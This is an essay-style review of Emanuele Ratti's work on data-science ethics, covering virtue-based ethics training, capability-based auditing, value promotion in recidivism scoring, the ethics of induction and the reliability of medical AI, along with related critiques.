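If moral attention is like a skill, universities should teach it the way they teach skills. American researchers usually study ethics in courses on the responsible conduct of research, which the National Institutes of Health began to require in 1989 and the National Science Foundation in 1997. In *Character comes from practice*, Bezuidenhout and Ratti (2024) argue that these courses were originally meant to shape character but often became a formality. Many data scientists never collect data from people or animals, and some don't write papers, so the standard cases on the treatment of subjects and on authorship have little to do with their work.

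Because people form habits by repetition, Bezuidenhout and Ratti see an opportunity in data work, where people clean, label and plot data over and over. If students learn to ask a moral question each time they clean a data set, the question may become part of the task. Bezuidenhout and Ratti admit that a short course can't produce a virtue, but point out that nobody expects a short programming course to produce an expert programmer either. They aim for "proto-virtues", first abilities that students can strengthen later.

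They apply the method in five steps at the summer schools in research data science run by two international data organisations, CODATA and the Research Data Alliance. *Ethics When You Least Expect It* also describes teaching data ethics in short courses. At the summer schools, teachers attach small ethics exercises to the technical lessons and add lectures and group discussions. One such exercise would fit naturally into a lesson on data cleaning. A student who prefers digital records to scans values speed and tidy data, and can then ask which patients are left out as a result.

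The case for this teaching rests on an analogy with skills rather than on measured changes in students. Repetition could also have the opposite effect, as it does when people click through a warning they have seen many times. A useful test would be to give students a data set with missing records some months after the course, without mentioning ethics, and count how many ask about the gaps. In *What Do We Teach to Engineering Students*, Ferdman and Ratti (2024) suggest judging a course by the activities it plans for building good habits as well as by its content. That is a sensible way to compare syllabuses, but it doesn't measure what students learned.

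### What one employee can change

Suppose a former student does notice the scans, but the manager wants the model by Friday. An employee can't change the deadline by having good character, and a company that profits from a biased product may replace an employee who keeps objecting to it. *Engaging the Ethics of Data Science in Practice*, published in Communications of the ACM, challenges critics' frequent assumption that data scientists are careless with their power, and has a section on where ethics is not enough. Teaching practitioners to see problems better will change little if many of them already see them.

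In the 2021 paper, Ratti and Graves partly concede the point. They write that data scientists can't know everything and should not design these systems alone, so social scientists and the people affected should take part in the decisions. Moral attention would help data scientists connect what these others say to a particular line of code or column of data. This matters because a patients' representative is unlikely to know that the scans exist, but the company still has to invite the representative. MacIntyre, whose account of practices influenced the Notre Dame project, thought that practices need virtues to resist the corrupting power of institutions, but that doesn't mean virtues are enough.

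In his work with Avigail Ferdman, a philosopher at the Technion in Israel, Ratti gives more attention to institutions. They divide an ethics course for engineers into three parts. The ethical part concerns the course's aim, which is to make moral reasoning a habit. They use "ethical" in the old sense of *ethos*, or character. The moral part covers the engineer's own conduct. The political part covers what members of a society owe one another and how they should make collective decisions when they reasonably disagree.

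Ferdman and Ratti imagine Beth, a computer scientist, and Tom, a philosopher, planning an ethics module on self-driving cars for a robotics course. Software that detects pedestrians may work less well for people with darker skin if the training images contain too few of them. Beth and Tom can teach students to see this as a danger to people who depend on their work, and to correct it in the design. No single engineer can settle other questions, such as how a fleet of cars should behave in traffic, or who gains and loses when software chooses the routes. Ferdman and Ratti treat these as decisions for a society to make through its institutions, so students need political philosophy too.

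The political part also gives the employee with the Friday deadline more options. According to a summary by SEFI, the European Society for Engineering Education, engineers can raise concerns with their employers, refuse to work for bad actors, and act together against the harmful effects of a culture that prizes speed. Collective action is the most promising of these, because a firm can replace one engineer more easily than a whole department. But a course can only prepare people for it, and laws and unions would have to protect those who try.

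### Spending as a stand-in for need

In their 2025 article, Ratti and Graves move from training individuals to auditing products, and they use the capability approach more ambitiously. In 2021 Nussbaum's list served as a guide to what data scientists should pay attention to. In the 2025 article, they count an AI tool as ethically controversial if it harms a central capability.

Their main example is a health-risk algorithm that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied in *Science* in 2019. American health systems use tools of this kind to find patients who need extra care, and apply them to about 200 million people. Obermeyer's team found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm automatically selected for extra help. The team calculated that this figure would rise to 46.5% if equally sick patients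 had the same chance of selection.

The algorithm did not use race as a variable. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and its designers used that cost to measure need. Sick people generally use more medical care, but only if they can get it. In the United States that can depend on insurance, a steady job, sufficient income and a nearby clinic. A person who lacks these may be very ill yet cost the system little. By using spending to measure need, the designers assumed that everyone had equal access to care. The algorithm therefore looked unbiased when analysts compared its predictions with actual costs, and the bias appeared only when they compared them with actual illness.

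In the language of capabilities, access to care is a conversion factor, and the algorithm worked well only for people who already had that access. Ratti and Graves conclude that developers should ask what users must already have to benefit from a tool, and then check how the design accounts for it. However, Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing risk scores with medical data, without any theory of capabilities. The approach can clearly describe a known failure, as it does here, but a stronger test would be whether it helps developers find one they would otherwise miss.

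Ratti and Graves come nearer to this with an imaginary company that delivers meals to people with diabetes and uses AI to choose the recipients. A purely medical approach would select patients by their blood sugar. An auditor who thinks about conversion factors would also ask whether patients have a freezer and a microwave, which homeless people may not, and would look for those who have no transport to a shop with fresh food. Adults also decide for themselves what to eat, so the company would have to consider what each patient wants. These questions are useful, but the theory is less helpful when there isn't enough money to help everyone. Nussbaum requires a minimum level of every central capability for everyone and allows no trade-offs between them, but Ratti and Graves note that she leaves the level unclear.

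They propose a four-step audit. The developers first document how they built the tool. Software then searches the documents for passages that bear on conversion factors, using terms the auditors chose. Ethicists or social scientists inside the company compare those passages with what they know about the people the tool is for. Finally, they meet the developers to discuss changes to the design.

This is the auditing project that IBM and Notre Dame funded, and Graves describes the search software as still in development. The software can search only what the developers wrote down, and few teams would write "we assume that everyone can see a doctor". An auditor who searched for "cost" might have caught the flaw in the health-risk algorithm, but only if they already suspected that cost was a problem. The auditors would also work for the company whose product they were judging, so the procedure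 gives moral attention a place in the organisation but doesn't make it independent.

The EU-funded project REALM provides outside scrutiny of medical software, which Ratti and his partners, including regulators, evaluate with data from ordinary care. Unlike an internal auditor, a regulator can require a company to fix a product, whether or not anyone there has noticed the problem.

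## How machine learning carries and promotes values: the work with Russo and after

### Influence in two directions

Many philosophers have held that moral and political values should play no part in deciding which scientific claims to accept, a view known as the value-free ideal. The best-known argument against it, the argument from inductive risk, is that scientists have to weigh the consequences of error when they decide how much evidence is enough. Ratti had discussed this argument at Notre Dame. Some defenders of the ideal reply that scientists should only report how probable a hypothesis is and leave it to others to act on it.

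That debate is about how values influence science. Ratti and Federica Russo, a philosopher at Utrecht University and University College London, argued in *Science and Values: A Two-Way Direction* (2024) that science also influences values. A concept or method can favour some values over others because of its own features, whatever its users intend. They call this value promotion. Unlike inductive risk, it doesn't depend on scientists being uncertain.

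Mainstream economists long excluded housework from their definition of labour. Ratti and Russo examine the effects of this definition, whereas critics usually look for the prejudices behind it. Governments rely on economists' work to make policy, so a definition that ignores housework makes it easier to neglect the people who do it, even if a particular economist does not intend this. Similarly, scientists who recognise only biochemical causes of obesity give governments reason to treat individual patients, while those who also recognise social causes give them reason to regulate the food industry and to think of health as a public good.

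Ratti and Russo adapt this idea from the philosopher of technology Hans Radder, who argued that a technology works only if the people around it follow certain norms. They write "promote" rather than "cause" because other things also affect whether people come to hold the value.

### Predicting crime and punishing it

Ratti and Russo's main example from machine learning is software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. American courts use such scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. The argument about sentencing has five steps:

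1. There are two main views of what punishment is for. On crime-control theories, it should protect the public from future crimes. On desert theories, it should give offenders what they deserve for what they have done.
2. Crime-control theories need prediction, because a court can't prevent someone's future crimes without some idea of who is likely to commit them.
3. Desert theories don't need it, because what people deserve depends on the harm they did and what they intended.
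4. The software's aim is to predict who will reoffend.
5. A court that uses it therefore adopts a goal of the crime-control theories and pushes other goals into the background.

Ratti and Russo think the software would favour crime control whichever variables it used, and even if its data were unbiased. They say the philosophers Dasha Pruss and Justin Biddle came close to the same argument, but stressed the variables in the software, such as family relationships or social and economic status.

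Their argument therefore differs from the public dispute over COMPAS, the best-known of these products. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica called COMPAS racially biased. Ratti, in *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction* (2026), explains that the two sides were using different measures of fairness. ProPublica pointed out that the software more often wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk and white defendants as low risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that defendants with the same rating reoffended at similar rates regardless of race. The first measure is called predictive equality and the second calibration.

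Both sides could be right, as an invented example shows. Suppose a tool rates 100 people in each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 60, of whom 36 reoffend | 20, of whom 12 reoffend |
| Rated low risk | 40, of whom 4 reoffend | 80, of whom 8 reoffend |
| Rated high risk among those who don't reoffend | 24 of 60 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

A high rating means a 60% chance of reoffending in both groups, and a low rating means a 10% chance, so the tool is well calibrated. Yet among people who will never commit another crime, those in group A are four times as likely to get a high rating as those in group B. Mathematicians have proved that no realistic tool can satisfy every such measure when the groups reoffend at different rates. Developers must decide which errors are worse, so values influence the science.

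But ProPublica and Northpointe both assumed that the court should be predicting. A judge who believes people should be punished as they deserve would object to both versions of the software for a different reason: two people who committed the same burglary with the same intentions could get different sentences because of what other people, who resemble them on paper, did after their release.

### Does using a tool promote its goal?

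Ratti and Russo go from saying that the software's goal is compatible with crime control to saying that its use promotes crime control. Compatibility alone doesn't support that conclusion, since a courthouse clock is compatible with every theory of punishment. Their argument is stronger than the word "compatible" suggests, because prediction is useful for crime control and largely irrelevant to the other theory. But the software can serve a goal without making people more committed to it. For that to happen, judges would have to give more weight to risk once they have a score.

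Ratti and Russo give some reason to expect this. They note that people who ask whether software is better than judges normally mean whether it predicts better, not whether it is better at establishing what someone deserves. The expectation is plausible, but it is a claim about how people behave, and their argument for it is conceptual. Researchers could test it by comparing sentences for the same offence before and after a court starts using scores. If the gap between the sentences of high-risk and low-risk defendants widened, that would support their claim.

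They concede that judges can disregard a score but say that it still promotes crime control. This is reasonable up to a point, since a medicine can tend to cause drowsiness without making every patient sleepy. But if judges everywhere ignored the scores, it would be hard to say what the software was promoting. Some judges also combine the two theories, using desert to set the range of acceptable sentences and risk to choose within it. These judges could use a score without giving up on desert.

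The argument is also less about machine learning than Ratti and Russo sometimes imply, because the decision to predict reoffending favours crime control whatever method is used. A parole board using a printed table of reoffending rates would favour it just as much. And a model trained to find how courts had punished comparable offences could be useful to a judge who cared only about giving offenders the punishment they deserve.

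Another objection, along the lines of one made by the philosopher Zina Ward, is that value promotion is trivial, because any choice with practical consequences will affect something people value. Ratti and Russo answer with Ward's own remark that it can be surprising which scientific choices advance which values. Their sentencing case is only partly surprising, since most people would expect crime forecasts to help those who want to prevent crime. It is less obvious that this effect would remain if all the bias were removed from the data, and that a court with perfectly fair software would therefore still have to decide whether to sentence people by forecast.

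### Assuming that the future will resemble the past

In his 2026 chapter, Ratti goes further and looks for the ethical problem in the reasoning that machine learning relies on. Most supervised systems use induction, drawing conclusions about new cases from old ones. Ratti divides these inferences into two parts. One is the uniformity of nature, the assumption that the future will resemble the past closely enough to be predicted from it. The other is the canons of inductive inference, further assumptions that narrow down which hypotheses are drawn from the same data.

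He illustrates this with a program that tells French Bulldogs from Boston Terriers by height and weight. It learns from dogs whose breed is already recorded, searching for a rule that sorts them with few mistakes. A straight line on a graph of height against weight might do this, but so might any number of wavy lines, and these rules would classify some new dogs differently. The engineers therefore have to restrict the set of rules the program searches, and this restriction is a canon. Learning from past dogs is also useful only if future dogs will be similar, which is the uniformity assumption.

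Ratti uses "canon" very broadly, for any choice that affects the final model. In a 2002 study, researchers built a program to find the places in DNA where cells start copying a gene. They left out examples from human chromosome 22, and Ratti notes that they didn't explain why. He counts this exclusion as a canon, along with the choice of algorithm and of performance measure. In his view, most of the ethics of machine learning is about canons, including the dispute over COMPAS. This focus gives the impression that some better combination of choices would always make a tool acceptable.

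Ratti thinks the uniformity assumption is harmless in genomics, where scientists need it to predict and control what they study. He sees two problems with applying it to people. People look back on what they have done, regret some of it and decide to change, but a system that treats the past as a guide to the future bypasses that reflection. People also make plans, which a system leaves out when it estimates their conduct from what similar people did. He says this can erode people's freedom to have an open future. A court could instead consider whether defendants regret the crime, whether poverty led them to it, or how sincere their plans are. Anyone who wants to protect an open future therefore has a reason not to use machine learning for such decisions, however well its developers choose the canons.

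The difficulty with these alternatives is that a judge who treats remorse as a sign that someone won't reoffend presumably does so because remorseful people have tended not to, and so relies on uniformity too. Ratti would have to say that the judge is treating the defendant as someone who can decide what to do next, rather than predicting. That position is coherent, but it is an objection to any sentencing by forecast, whether by a human or a machine.

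He also overstates what a score implies when he writes that uniformity leaves people "doomed to repeat" the past. A 30% risk of reoffending is compatible with either outcome, and a model can include signs of change, such as a completed course of treatment. His concern is more convincing when someone acts on the score, because a defendant who stays in prison due to a high score has no chance to prove it wrong.

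### Sterkenburg on underdetermination

Ratti takes much of his account of canons from the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, who draws a more sweeping conclusion from it. Johnson starts from underdetermination, the fact that the same data always fit more than one hypothesis. Engineers therefore need canons, such as a preference for simple rules, to choose among them. Johnson argues that nobody can cleanly separate canons that aim at truth from those that express social values, and concludes that machine learning algorithms can't be free of values even in principle.

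Tom Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, a preprint dated December 2025, replies that this is too quick. One of his examples is a program from 1989 that learned to read handwritten digits from American mail. Countless rules would have fitted the training images. The engineers narrowed them down by assuming that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting in another, and that a digit stays the same if it moves slightly to one side. They made these assumptions because they thought them true of handwriting, which is an epistemic reason, one that concerns knowledge, rather than a moral one.

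Sterkenburg adds that engineers also have a general mathematical reason to restrict the rules. Suppose a program picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on its training data. If the set of permitted rules is simple enough and there are enough examples, a theorem guarantees that, with high probability,

error on new cases ≤ error of the best rule in the set + a small margin

This justifies a preference for simplicity by its effect on accuracy, without any appeal to social values.

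Sterkenburg still thinks machine learning inevitably involves judgements that go beyond the epistemic. Engineers choose some measures of error partly because they are easy to compute with, and their choices about the algorithm are hard to separate from earlier ones about which problem to solve. But he thinks one finds these judgements by examining how engineers work, and can't simply deduce them from underdetermination.

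Sterkenburg mentions Ratti only in footnotes, and says in one that Ratti expresses "similar ideas" to Johnson's. The criticism affects Ratti less than Johnson, because Ratti deliberately leaves open whether a canon is epistemic and so doesn't need to claim that the line can't be drawn. It does show that calling something a canon doesn't establish whether it involves a moral value. The decision to leave out chromosome 22, for example, may well have had a purely technical reason. Sterkenburg also suggests treating a fairness measure as part of the goal engineers set, not as an assumption they need in order to reach it. If he is right, the COMPAS dispute was not about canons in Johnson's sense, although it would still fit Ratti's much looser definition.

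Sterkenburg's argument does not affect Ratti's argument about the open future. The theorem depends on something like uniformity, since it holds only if new cases come from the same source as the old ones, and Sterkenburg accepts that this is implausible for some real problems. Nor does his argument affect the claim about value promotion, because that claim concerns the effects of a method, while he examines engineers' reasons for choosing one. He agrees with Ward that the general claim about effects is trivial, but adds that particular cases are worth studying, and cites Ratti and Russo.

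### When to rely on medical AI

Ratti has asked how anyone can know that a medical tool is reliable, though he does not oppose prediction in medicine. In 2019 the philosopher Alex London argued that doctors don't need to understand how an opaque system reaches its results if rigorous tests show that it works. They already prescribe drugs without knowing how the drugs act on the body.

Ratti and Graves responded in 2022 that London's proposal was more useful to regulators than to individual doctors, who lack the resources to evaluate such systems. They also thought medical software was more like a device, such as a stethoscope, than like a drug. To assess a device, a regulator needs to know how its makers built it as well as how it performs. Ratti and Graves therefore wanted developers to document each stage of their work and justify the main technical choices, including the value judgements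 behind them. This would explain the developers' practices, whereas most research on "explainable AI" tries to explain what happens inside the algorithm.

A well-known system for pneumonia patients rated those with asthma as unlikely to die. The data were accurate, but asthmatic patients survived because hospitals treated them aggressively. A hospital deciding whom to treat first needs to know how much danger patients would be in without that care. Developers who had to explain why their data suited this purpose would have had a good chance of noticing the problem.

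In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026), Ratti and his Bristol colleague Lena Zuchowski return to the comparison with drugs, this time comparing the process of developing a drug with that of building a machine learning system. They call this a "generative analogy", which supplies a research strategy instead of predicting a fact. They model it on George Gamow's idea of treating DNA as a code, which Ratti had used in 2017 to make a point about open-mindedness.

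Researchers who develop a drug find out more than whether a molecule works. They learn which dose to give, which patients benefit and what outcome to expect. London and Jonathan Kimmelman call this body of information an intervention ensemble. Ratti and Zuchowski propose a "learning ensemble" for software, with three dimensions:

- The *boundaries of reliability* are the conditions under which the developers built the system, including its data, hardware and intended users.
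- *Performance* covers how well it does, for whom, and why the developers chose those measures.
- *Function* covers what the system is for, and the evidence that its outputs serve that purpose.

This information should help people judge whether the system works in its original setting, which Ratti and Zuchowski call ensemble-reliability, and whether it will work in a new one, which they call use-reliability. A hospital with different scanners or patients needs to know about use-reliability.

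Their most striking case is a 2020 study that used data from The Cancer Genome Atlas and reported that a machine learning system could detect cancer from traces of microbial DNA with 95% to 100% accuracy. In 2023 other scientists showed that much of the supposedly microbial DNA was probably human. Tumour DNA has many mutations, which can make it hard to match to the standard human genome, and microbial databases contain mislabelled human sequences. Some of the microbes the system relied on had never been found in people, and a few were known only from extreme environments. This could not be seen from the accuracy figures, but anyone who checked the data and results against existing biology had reason to doubt them.

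The proposal is sensible, though both failures came to light without it, and developers can't document contamination in a database if they don't know about it. Ratti and Zuchowski also don't say how much weight each piece of information should have, or how much information is enough. They call transparency about the algorithm "redundant", yet they recommend explainability tools for catching systems that rely on irrelevant parts of an image. It would be better to say that such transparency is sometimes useful but neither necessary nor sufficient.

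### Three kinds of AI ethics

Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, tries to bring some order to the field. He argues that people who call themselves AI ethicists do three different jobs:

- *Ethics and AI* compares what a system does, and what it is for, with moral and political commitments that a society already has. An ethicist might argue that an automated mortgage system excludes people unlawfully, without knowing much about how it works.
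- *Ethics in AI* is about designing the internal parts of a system, such as its training data and the measures its developers use, so that they reflect such commitments. This requires technical knowledge, and often some skill in persuading a company to accept limits on its product.
- *Ethics of AI* studies how systems and the shared practices around them, such as science or education, change each other. For example, a recommender system may keep people from meeting other views of what is worth pursuing in life.

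Ratti places his own work on the capability approach under ethics of AI. The argument over COMPAS's fairness measures belongs to ethics in AI.

Value alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. Ratti treats it as a question of design, and cites Iason Gabriel's work on which values to choose and how to encode them. He also discusses Alex London and Hoda Heidari, who worry that alignment research concentrates on the values of the rich countries where most developers live. They put the capability approach into formal terms so that engineers can build systems that help the people who use them.

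Ratti mentions safety as a growing concern within "ethics and AI", where researchers can understand it as the medical principle of doing no harm. That category suits the question of which risks a society should accept. But much safety research consists of training, testing and monitoring systems, which by his definitions is closer to "ethics in AI". He also says that systems can endanger safety because of how people have designed them. The article classifies alignment and safety research but does not assess how well either is going.

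Ratti uses the classification to defend ethical principles against critics such as Luke Munn, who in 2023 called AI ethics useless because its principles are vague, remote from practice and without consequences for those who ignore them. Ratti replies that Munn expects principles to function as rules. He compares them to a constitution, which gives a community general direction and leaves it to work out specific standards. American research ethics developed this way after the Belmont Report of the late 1970s, which set out three broad principles for research on human subjects. On this view, Munn judges work in ethics and AI by the standards of ethics in AI, where a proposal does fail if engineers can't apply it.

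This answers the complaint about vagueness well but is less effective against the complaint about consequences, because constitutions usually have courts to enforce them. A company that publishes principles and never turns them into standards has not done what Ratti says communities must do, and Munn's criticism of it would be fair.
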